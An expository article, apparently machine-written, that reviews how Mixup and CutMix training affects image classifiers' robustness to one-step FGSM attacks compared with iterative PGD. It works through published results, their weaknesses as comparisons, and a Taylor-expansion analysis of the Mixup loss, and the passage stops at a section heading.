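# Mixup and CutMix as partial defences against one-step adversarial attacks

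## The attacks and the two ways of mixing training images

Mixup and CutMix are data augmentation methods for training image classifiers, neural networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Mixup blends two training images into a weighted average and blends their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and weights the two labels by the area each image occupies. Researchers introduced both methods mainly to make classifiers more accurate on new images, but the methods also make classifiers harder to fool with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that shifts every pixel of an image by a small amount in one step. Most of this protection disappears when an attacker takes several smaller steps while keeping the total change to each pixel within the same limit, so the protection may have been weaker than the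 FGSM results suggested.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to the image x + r, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, while adjusting a penalty on the size of r. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the altered images could look identical to the originals. Random noise causes far fewer mistakes, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change, as Kurakin, Goodfellow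 and Bengio note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016).

In most later work, the attacker does as much damage as possible within a fixed limit, rather than looking for the smallest change that works. This perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108, and every value in the image may change at once. Some papers write the same limit as 8, others as 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use 8/255 as their example of a simple threat model and judge that robustness to small bounded changes of this kind remains largely unsolved. The limit has to be small for the problem to make sense, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half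 its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

A threat model sets out what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target network's own gradients, which requires access to its weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this as a very strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not use those gradients. Some black-box attackers send the network many slightly different images and record how its answers change. Others use a transfer attack, in which they make adversarial examples on their own substitute network and try them on the target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes.

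Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack and a named limit. The figure means little without both names, and it also depends on the source of the gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested it at a limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. Accuracy was 64.2% when they ran the same attack on a separately trained copy and tested the network on the resulting images, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images. Any such figure is an upper bound on the network's real robustness, because a better attack may still find adversarial examples within the same limit.

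### One step and many steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and proposed an explanation for why such small changes do so much harm. A purely linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the sum grows by about 5.9, although each value moves by only the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Random noise changes the sum far less because its increases and decreases largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

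To apply it to a deep network, the attacker needs the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the pixels change. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights; the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The FGSM formula is

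x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged, so the size of a nonzero entry doesn't affect how far the pixel moves. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 becomes 108 if raising it increases the loss, and 92 if lowering it does.

If the loss were linear in the pixels, no change within the limit could raise it more than FGSM's. FGSM is also the most damaging attack possible on logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it against a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with a limit of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network the loss is not linear, so a direction that increases it at the original image may stop increasing it before the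 change reaches the limit.

Kurakin and colleagues, in their paper on the physical world, extended FGSM by applying it repeatedly with a small step. They recomputed the gradient each time and clipped any pixel that had strayed more than ε from its original value. They named this the basic iterative method, and other papers call it I-FGSM. Each step moved a pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which comes to ten steps for a limit of 8. Mądry and colleagues placed the scheme within a standard family of optimisation methods, projected gradient descent (PGD). The update is

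xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues also started the attack from a random point within the limit instead of the original image, and in some tests they restarted it many times. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the random start as an option. Without it, PGD and I-FGSM are the same attack.

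Suppose a pixel's value is 100, the limit on its change is 8, the step size is 2, and the random start puts it at 103. Three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings 109 back to 108. If the gradient at the new image has the opposite sign for this pixel, the next step takes it back to 106, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

The correction takes more computing time. Each gradient computation requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM computes one gradient per image, while PGD computes one per step for each restart. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, FGSM takes 50,000 gradient computations and 20-step PGD takes a million. For their hardest test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image. FGSM also has only one setting, ε,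 and can be written in one line of code. It was therefore a convenient check for papers mainly about something else.

FGSM is a weak check. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues' *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that, for the same limit on perturbation size, iterative attacks generally cause more errors than single-step ones, but the examples they produce transfer less well to other networks. Researchers have since assembled stronger tests, including AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks.

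### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training lowers the average loss over the training images, either as they are or after ordinary augmentation such as flips and crops. Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images, which the training program makes afresh as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the limit ]

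FGSM and PGD are two approximate ways of solving the attacker's problem, which is the inner maximum. In each training step, the program attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With seven-step PGD, every update needs eight gradient computations instead of one. The CIFAR-10 network was also less accurate on unaltered images, scoring 87.3% compared with 95.2% under standard training.

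Training on one-step adversarial examples can greatly improve a network's accuracy against one-step attacks while barely improving it against iterative ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on batches in which one-step adversarial examples replaced half of the images. At a perturbation limit of 8, its accuracy under the one-step attack was 74.5%, against 27.2% for a network with standard training. Under the iterative version of the attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, against 1.8% for the standard network. NIST still counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that it requires a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

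Mixup and CutMix fall under standard training. Neither puts an attacker in the loop, and each weight update still takes one gradient computation.

### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, form each training example from two randomly chosen images, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂:

mixed image = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

mixed label = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

Each label is a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so averaging two labels splits the 1 between their classes. If both images belong to the same class, the label doesn't change. The mixing weight λ (lambda) is the first image's share of the mix.

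The program draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric on the range from 0 to 1. This α is unrelated to the step size in PGD. When α is close to 0, λ almost always falls near 0 or 1, so one image dominates and the procedure is practically ordinary training. At α = 1, every mixing weight is equally likely. Large values of α concentrate λ around one half, so nearly every training picture is an even blend. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved on ordinary training, while large values led to underfitting, meaning that the network fitted even its training data poorly.

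Each training step starts with a small batch of images and a randomly drawn λ. In the version that Zhang and colleagues settled on, the program shuffles a copy of the batch and pairs each image with the one at the same position in the copy. It averages the pixels and the labels of each pair with weights λ and 1 − λ, runs the network on the mixed images, computes the loss against the mixed labels and updates the network's weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss against a mixed label equals the sum of the losses against the two original labels, weighted by λ and 1 − λ.

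In Mixup, the averaged labels matter as much as the averaged images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured a test error of 4.24% when they mixed both. When they mixed the images but gave each result the label of its dominant image, the error was 5.17%, practically the same as the 5.18% they got with no mixing at its better setting. Mixup trains the model to shift its output in proportion as one image fades into another.

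*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) applies the same averaging to the network's internal activations, at a randomly chosen layer for each batch. If the input layer is the only option, the method reduces to Mixup.

### CutMix

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, started from a different family of methods. Cutout, for example, blanks out a square of each training image so that the network cannot rely on one telling detail, such as a dog's head, and has to use the rest of the animal as well. The blank area carries no information, and Yun and colleagues regarded that as waste. They filled the hole with the matching region of another training image:

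mixed image = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

mixed label = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

M is a mask of the same width and height as the image, with 0 inside a rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so each pixel of the result comes entirely from one image or the other. Yun and colleagues also drew λ from Beta(α, α), with α = 1 throughout. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle has width W√(1 − λ) and height H√(1 − λ), so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image.

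The training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and shuffle a copy of it to form pairs.
2. Draw λ, and draw the centre of the rectangle at random from anywhere in the image.
3. Work out the rectangle's edges from λ, and cut off any part that falls outside the image.
4. Copy the pixels inside the rectangle from the second image of each pair into the first.
5. Reset λ to the share of the first image that is actually left, and mix the labels with this corrected value.
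6. Run the network on the mixed images, compute the loss and update the weights.

The reset in step 5 corrects the label when a rectangle near the border loses part of its area. Without the reset, the label would overstate the second image's share.

### A cat and a dog at λ = 0.75

Suppose the first image shows a cat, the second shows a dog, both are 224 by 224 pixels, and λ is 0.75. At one position, the cat image has a pixel value of 200 and the dog image has a value of 40. Mixup gives that position a value of 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160, and it uses the same weights at every other position. The result looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through it. Its label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog.

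Under CutMix, each side of the rectangle measures 224 × √0.25 = 112 pixels. A 112 by 112 patch of the dog picture covers 12,544 of the 50,176 pixels, exactly a quarter, so the label is again 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. The pixel in question is now 200 if it lies outside the patch and 40 if it lies inside. If the centre of the rectangle falls 28 pixels from the left border, at mid-height, the program cuts off the 28 columns that stick out. The remaining patch of 84 by 112 pixels covers 18.75% of the picture, and the label becomes 0.8125 cat and 0.1875 dog.

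Mixup and CutMix can therefore produce images that have exactly the same label but look very different. A Mixup image looks slightly unnatural throughout, while any small region of a CutMix image looks like part of an ordinary photograph unless it crosses the edge of the patch.

### What the methods were for

Both papers are mainly about generalisation, meaning accuracy on pictures outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues tried two training schedules, and in the longer one Mixup lowered the ImageNet error of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 23.6% to 22.1%. Yun and colleagues used a different schedule and reported that CutMix lowered the error from 23.68% to 21.40%. They also wanted networks that could locate an object in a picture when the training labels gave only its class. Mixup tended to do slightly worse than ordinary training on this task.

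Robustness to attack was a side finding for both methods, although Zhang and colleagues name sensitivity to adversarial examples in their Mixup abstract, along with memorisation, as one of the faults they hoped to relieve. Only one of their eight sets of experiments deals with it; the others cover topics such as speech recognition, wrong labels and image generation. The evidence for CutMix is one small table of accuracies under white-box FGSM at 8/255. Both papers reported a gain under FGSM, but only Zhang and colleagues also ran an iterative attack, ten steps of I-FGSM at a limit of 4.

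## What was measured under one-step attacks

The 2017 Mixup paper first reported that networks trained with mixing withstand FGSM better than ordinary ones. Other research groups have since repeated the test on other networks and datasets, and with newer mixing methods, and found a gain each time. The gain varies widely in size and is usually smaller when the attacker makes the adversarial examples on a different network.

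### White-box results for Mixup, CutMix and Manifold Mixup

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. They trained two copies in the ordinary way and one with Mixup, and limited perturbations to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the white-box tests, they attacked one ordinary network and the Mixup network. In the transfer tests, they made adversarial examples on one ordinary network and tried them on the other two networks. Top-1 error is the usual measure. Top-5 error counts a mistake only when the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

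| Attack | Top-1 error, standard | Top-1 error, Mixup | Top-5 error, standard | Top-5 error, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| White-box I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Transferred FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| Transferred I-FGSM, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Mixup lowered the top-1 error under white-box FGSM by 15.5 percentage points. Better accuracy on unaltered images explains little of this gain, since ResNet-101's error on those images was 22.0% after standard training and 20.8% after Mixup with the longer of the two training schedules.

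Mixup's advantage under FGSM nearly disappeared under I-FGSM, which took ten steps within the same perturbation limit. On a validation set of 50,000 images, the Mixup network classified about 200 correctly under I-FGSM, a top-1 error of 99.6%, compared with about 50 for the ordinary network. Under FGSM, the Mixup network classified about 12,400 correctly and the ordinary network about 4,650. By top-5 error, the Mixup network did worse than the ordinary one under I-FGSM.

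Zhang and colleagues described the Mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM "in terms of Top-1 error", but the errors differ by a factor of only 1.2. The 2.7 comes from dividing the accuracies, 24.8% by 9.3%. A ratio of accuracies is a poor summary of robustness because it grows very large when the baseline is close to zero. For white-box I-FGSM, the same calculation divides 0.4% by 0.1% and gives a fourfold improvement, although the Mixup network still misclassifies 996 of every 1,000 images.

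In 2019, Yun and colleagues tested networks against white-box FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 11.5% |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 24.4% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 31.0% |

The four networks' accuracies differ by at most 2.3 points on unaltered images but by up to 22.8 points under attack. Cutout, which hides part of the picture but adds nothing from a second image and leaves the label unchanged, gained 3.3 points under attack, while CutMix gained 22.8. Hiding part of the picture therefore probably accounts for little of CutMix's effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the pasted pixels or the mixed label produced the gain. Yun and colleagues trained a CutMix variant that gave each picture the single label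 of its larger part, but they measured only its accuracy on unaltered images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes.

The largest gains were measured on small images. In 2018, Verma and colleagues reported white-box FGSM results for Mixup and Manifold Mixup. On CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy without mixing, 71.5% with Mixup and 77.5% with Manifold Mixup. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the accuracies for a wider network were 21.5%, 57.0% and 65.9%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, they reported 40.7% for Mixup and 45.0% for Manifold Mixup but gave no result for a network trained without mixing.

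Their CIFAR-10 table also includes the 56.1% accuracy under FGSM that Mądry and colleagues published for a network trained on PGD examples. Mixup scores 15 points higher than adversarial training, and Manifold Mixup 21 points higher. That ranking is unreliable even for FGSM, because Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 and Verma and colleagues don't state theirs. It also doesn't hold under stronger attacks. The adversarially trained network was only about ten points less accurate under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, whereas Verma and colleagues found no significant benefit from Manifold Mixup against PGD. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network led even under FGSM, with 72.8%.

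Verma and colleagues wrote that Manifold Mixup moves the boundary between classes away from the data in only some directions, and that readers should not confuse this with full adversarial robustness.

### FGSM as the usual test for newer methods

Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, noted that researchers who tested mixing methods against adversarial examples most often used white-box FGSM. Many of the methods they surveyed refine CutMix. One weakness of CutMix is that a randomly placed patch may contain only background. For example, a patch of grass from a dog picture still adds "dog" to the label.

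In *SaliencyMix*, Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020) found the most eye-catching point of one image and pasted the patch around it into another. Their ResNet-50 scored 32.96% on ImageNet under FGSM, against 31.0% for CutMix. The accuracies they list for standard training, Cutout, Mixup and CutMix match those in the CutMix paper exactly, so they probably copied these and attacked only their own network. They give no perturbation limit for the attack.

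SaliencyMix's two-point lead means little if the two figures come from different runs of the test, as a later experiment shows. In *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation*, Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2023), including Sangdoo Yun, the first author of the CutMix paper, again attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with FGSM at a limit of 8/255. The ordinary network scored 14.3% instead of 8.2%, and the CutMix network 40.9% instead of 31.0%. The gain from CutMix was similar in both papers, at 22.8 points in the earlier one and 26.6 in the later one, but the CutMix network's score differed by almost ten points, about five times SaliencyMix's lead.

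Jeong and colleagues tested DCutMix, which combines patches from three or more images. With three images, it scored 32.9% under FGSM, eight points below CutMix. They suspected that the extra patches too often showed background, so they tried a version that picks eye-catching patches, as SaliencyMix does. It scored 41.4%, half a point above CutMix.

Saha and Garain (2024), in *Region Mixup*, divided each training image into four tiles and blended each tile with the matching tile of a different image. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 three times with each method and reported the average accuracy under white-box FGSM:

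| Dataset | CutMix | Mixup | Region Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.1% | 18.6% | 22.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images. The comparison leaves out standard training, so it does not measure how much any of the three methods improved on it.

Unusually, Saha and Garain explained why they ran no multi-step gradient attack. They wrote that the strength of iterative PGD "diminishes the practical relevance of any observed performance enhancements", and cited the Mixup paper as a precedent, although Zhang and colleagues had also run I-FGSM, a multi-step attack. The explanation weakens the claim it is meant to support, because if the improvement is too small to matter once the attacker takes more steps, the FGSM figures measure resistance to FGSM and are weak evidence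 of resistance to attackers in general.

The experiments also included a black-box test, the Square attack, which changes square regions of the image at random and keeps the changes that do the most harm. With 100 queries per image on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 52.2% for Mixup, 51.4% for Region Mixup and 31.8% for CutMix, so Region Mixup lost the lead over Mixup that it had under FGSM. On Tiny ImageNet, the three networks kept between 17.0% and 25.0% accuracy, roughly ten times their accuracy under FGSM, so an attack with so few queries was a mild test there.

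*S²-FracMix* (2026), which compares six mixing methods on ResNet-18, still uses FGSM error as the only adversarial measure in its robustness table. The error is 88.2% for CutMix and 72.5% for the new method, which is also more accurate on unaltered images (82.7% against 79.5%). The table doesn't include a network trained without mixing.

*Intra-class Patch Swap for Self-Distillation* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-100 under both FGSM and I-FGSM at several perturbation limits. It compares Mixup, Cutout and CutMix with a new method that swaps patches between images of the same class. According to the paper, the new method lost less accuracy than the others as the limit grew, most visibly under I-FGSM at a limit of 0.05. Testing at several limits also exposes methods that do well at one limit and fail at the next.

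### Adversarial examples made on another network

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Mixup also lowered the top-1 error on transferred adversarial examples, by 11.0 points for FGSM and by 16.4 points for I-FGSM. It had given no gain against the multi-step I-FGSM attack in the white-box setting.

Zhang and colleagues reported that mixup was "1.25 times more robust" to transferred FGSM attacks. This could be a ratio of accuracies (54.0% to 43.0%, or 1.26) or of errors (57.0% to 46.0%, or 1.24). The gain was 11.0 percentage points, down from 15.5 in the white-box test, which is a smaller drop than comparing 1.25 with the white-box figure of 2.7 might suggest.

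The set-up of this test favours Mixup. The adversarial examples came from a network with the same architecture and standard training as the ordinary target, whereas the Mixup target was trained differently. Adversarial examples tend to transfer better between networks trained in the same way, an effect Mądry and colleagues had also seen with their adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Some of Mixup's advantage may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two networks. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by making the examples on a second Mixup network.

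CutMix gained much less from transfer tests. Jeong and colleagues made PGD examples at a limit of 8/255 on two ordinary networks, one a ResNet-50 trained from a different random start and the other a deeper ResNet-152. These are the accuracies of the ordinary and CutMix versions of ResNet-50, with the white-box result for comparison:

| Attack | Standard | CutMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 14.3% | 40.9% | 26.6 points |
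| PGD examples from another ResNet-50 | 40.7% | 43.4% | 2.6 points |
| PGD examples from ResNet-152 | 46.0% | 51.1% | 5.1 points |

CutMix already led by 2.3 points on unaltered images, so ordinary accuracy could account for nearly all of the 2.6-point difference. Access to a network's gradients should give an attacker a large advantage, and in the table it greatly increased the damage to the ordinary network. Oddly, it made almost no difference to the damage done to the CutMix network.

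Jeong and colleagues used one step in their white-box test and many in their transfer tests, so both the number of steps and the source of the gradients changed. Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, used FGSM throughout and changed only the source of the gradients. They trained ResNet-50 on part of ImageNet, with 948 classes and 400 training images per class, and made the adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-50 with standard training. The perturbation limit was 0.05, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Error under attack was 81.7% for standard training, 75.6% for Mixup and 81.2% for CutMix. CutMix had the lowest error of the three on unaltered images, 30.9% against 33.8% for standard training, but lost most of that lead under attack.

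Tran and colleagues propose training with a version of Mixup that adjusts the mixing weight to raise the loss before each update of the network. With the larger of two step sizes for this adjustment, the error on the transferred examples fell to 63.6%, while the error on unaltered images rose slightly, from 32.1% with plain Mixup to 32.6%.

Part of Mixup's gain under FGSM thus remains when the adversarial examples are made on other networks, but most of CutMix's gain is lost. CutMix's large white-box figures depend heavily on the attacker using that network's own gradient at the original image.

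### Why the figures do not form a ranking

It is tempting to put all the white-box FGSM accuracies in one table and look for the best method.

| Study | Dataset and network | Limit | Standard | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 4/255 | 9.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Yun and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 8.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Jeong and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 14.3% | – | 40.9% |
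| Verma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | not stated | 36.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Saha and Garain | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | not stated | – | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Verma and colleagues | CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | not stated | – | 40.7% | – |
| Saha and Garain | CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | not stated | – | 18.6% | 13.1% |

It is reasonable to compare accuracies within a row, where one team trained and attacked the networks under similar conditions, but not between rows. Mixup has almost the same accuracy in the first two rows, although the limit in the second is twice as large. This doesn't show that doubling the limit is harmless, because the networks also differ in depth, length of training and α, the setting that controls how evenly Mixup blends two images. In their ordinary ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.2 for ResNet-101, which leaves most training images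 nearly unmixed, while Yun and colleagues used α = 1.

The CIFAR-10 rows differ by 19 points for the same method and architecture. Ordinary accuracy can't explain the difference, since the two Mixup networks scored 96.2% and 95.9% on unaltered images. Verma and colleagues trained for 1,200 epochs and Saha and Garain for 400. Saha and Garain also trained on unmixed images at every step, adding the loss on these to the loss on mixed ones. Neither paper states its attack's perturbation limit, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the attack. Lewy and Mańdziuk had already remarked that Verma and colleagues' CIFAR-100 figures were visibly better than those from other work and lacked details of the set-up.

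The datasets also have different lower and upper reference points for accuracy. Random guessing is correct on 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% of ImageNet images. Accuracy on unaltered images, a rough upper limit on accuracy under attack, is about 96% for the CIFAR-10 networks and between 76% and 79% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Studies differ on whether Mixup or CutMix does better under one-step attacks. CutMix leads by 6.6 points in the ImageNet test of Yun and colleagues, but Mixup leads by 16 points in the CIFAR-10 test of Saha and Garain. Lewy and Mańdziuk found the same pattern in 2021 and called the results inconclusive. Methods that average pixels led on CIFAR-100, while SaliencyMix, which pastes patches, led on ImageNet.

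Accuracy under FGSM also varies by chance between training runs. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, Saha and Garain give a spread of 6.6 points either way for Mixup and 5.2 points for Region Mixup, whose lead was 6.6 points. Mixup's spread on unaltered images was about a tenth of a point, so networks with nearly the same accuracy on those images can differ greatly under FGSM. The ImageNet papers give a single FGSM figure for each network, with no spread, so another training run might well have reversed a lead as small as SaliencyMix's two points or the half point between CutMix and the improved DCutMix.

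## How Mixup changes a network's response to small perturbations

Mixup doesn't train on attacked images, so it isn't obvious why it should help against FGSM. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Linjun Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the Mixup loss is at least as high as an estimate of the worst loss an attacker could cause, so lowering the Mixup loss also limits this estimated loss. The proof probably covers only very small perturbations of images and doesn't compare Mixup with standard training, so it is at best a partial explanation of the gains under FGSM.

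### Replacing mixed labels with moved images

The robustness proof deals with two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The network computes a score f(x) for each image x and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. Its predicted probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is

L(x, y) = log(1 + e^(f(x))) − y · f(x)

Suppose a Mixup image is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. Cross-entropy weights the losses for the two labels by these shares, so picking a single label at random, "cat" with probability 0.75 and "dog" with probability 0.25, would give the same loss on average. The training example would then be either a cat picture moved a quarter of the way towards a dog picture and labelled "cat", or a dog picture moved three quarters of the way towards a cat picture and labelled "dog".

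Both cases have the same form. A training image x moves part of the way towards a randomly chosen training image r and keeps its own label:

moved image = x + (1 − λ) · (r − x), with label y

The distribution of λ changes, because the random pick favours the image with the larger share. If the Mixup program draws λ from Beta(α, α), then λ follows Beta(α + 1, α) in the rewritten version. With α = 1, a move of less than half the way becomes three times as likely as a longer one. The average length of a move, as a fraction of the distance from x to r, is

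E[1 − λ] = α / (2α + 1)

where E stands for the average. It is 1/3 for α = 1 and 1/7 for α = 0.2, and it stays below 1/2 however large α becomes. Up to this point the argument is exact. Averaged over all pairs of training images, the Mixup loss equals the ordinary loss on the moved images.

In *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (2019), Archambault, Mao and colleagues had already proved this equivalence for any loss that is linear in the label. They chose the name because adversarial training also changes an image while keeping its label. The comparison is loose because an attacker picks the direction that raises the loss most, while Mixup moves each image towards another chosen at random.

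### The three added terms

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then estimated the loss on a moved image from the network's behaviour at the original image. They used a second-order Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the value, slope and curvature of a function at one point. Their Lemma 3.1 expresses the Mixup loss as the ordinary loss plus three terms, with a remainder that the later theorems leave out:

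Mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + slope term + squared-slope term + curvature term

The names are descriptive; the paper numbers the terms R₁, R₂ and R₃. For one training image x, they are

slope term = E[1 − λ] · (p − y) · ∇f(x) · (x̄ − x)

squared-slope term = ½ · E[(1 − λ)²] · p(1 − p) · mean over r of [∇f(x) · (r − x)]²

curvature term = ½ · E[(1 − λ)²] · (p − y) · mean over r of [(r − x)ᵀ ∇²f(x) (r − x)]

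Here ∇f(x) is the input gradient of the score, ∇²f(x) is the matrix of its second derivatives, and x̄ is the average of all training images. The product ∇f(x) · (r − x) is the first-order estimate of the change in score from x to r. For a symmetric Beta distribution, E[(1 − λ)²] is half of E[1 − λ], so it is 1/6 for α = 1 and 1/14 for α = 0.2.

The slope term is positive when moving an input towards the average image would make the network less sure of the correct label. Training can reduce this term by making the score change more slowly in that direction, or by making the network more confident, which brings p − y closer to zero.

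The squared-slope term is never negative. It penalises large gradients in the directions in which training images differ from one another, most heavily where they differ most. It does not penalise gradients in directions in which the images don't differ, but an attacker may use any direction. Photographs differ mainly in broad areas of light and dark and much less in fine pixel-to-pixel patterns, so the penalty is probably weak for some of the patterns FGSM can use. The factor p(1 − p) also makes the penalty small for confident predictions, falling from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

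The curvature term can have either sign, so it is not a simple penalty on curvature. For an image of class 1, p − y is negative, and the term falls if the score curves upwards on the way to other images, which slows the drop in the score. For class 0, the term falls if the score curves downwards. The term disappears in networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, because these networks are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

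A similar analysis applies to CutMix. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) reports that CutMix's penalty on input gradients depends on the distances between pixels.

### How good the approximation is

A Taylor expansion is most reliable for small changes, and moving an image a third of the way to another is a large change. To check the approximation, Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a two-layer ReLU network on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, once with the true Mixup loss and once with the approximation. The loss curves were close throughout training.

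Even so, the approximation must fail for very confident networks, because extreme confidence lowers the approximate loss but raises the true Mixup loss. Suppose a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a layer may add to its outputs) classifies every training image correctly. As all its scores are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the ordinary loss goes to zero, and so do the added terms, because p − y and p(1 − p) shrink faster than the scores grow. But with two equally common classes, cats and dogs, and α = 1, half of all pairs combine a cat with a dog, and every prediction for a mixed label has some loss. The average true loss therefore can't fall below 0.25, using natural logarithms.

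With more than two classes, Mixup can also encourage a network to become more sensitive to small perturbations. In *MixupE*, Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) extended the expansion to derivatives of every order and examined the slope term for networks with a separate score for each class. The term is a sum over the classes, each with its own gradient and coefficient. Where a coefficient is negative, a larger gradient lowers the loss. On CIFAR-10, Zou and colleagues tracked the smallest coefficient over all classes and images for two networks and found negative values early in training.

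The smallest of so many values is weak evidence about the typical one, so the result does not show that Mixup enlarges gradients overall, though it does show that shrinking gradients is not all Mixup does. Zou and colleagues penalized the absolute value of an estimate of the slope term, so that it could no longer turn negative, and reported 0.8 points more accuracy on ImageNet than with plain Mixup.

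### The bound on the adversarial loss

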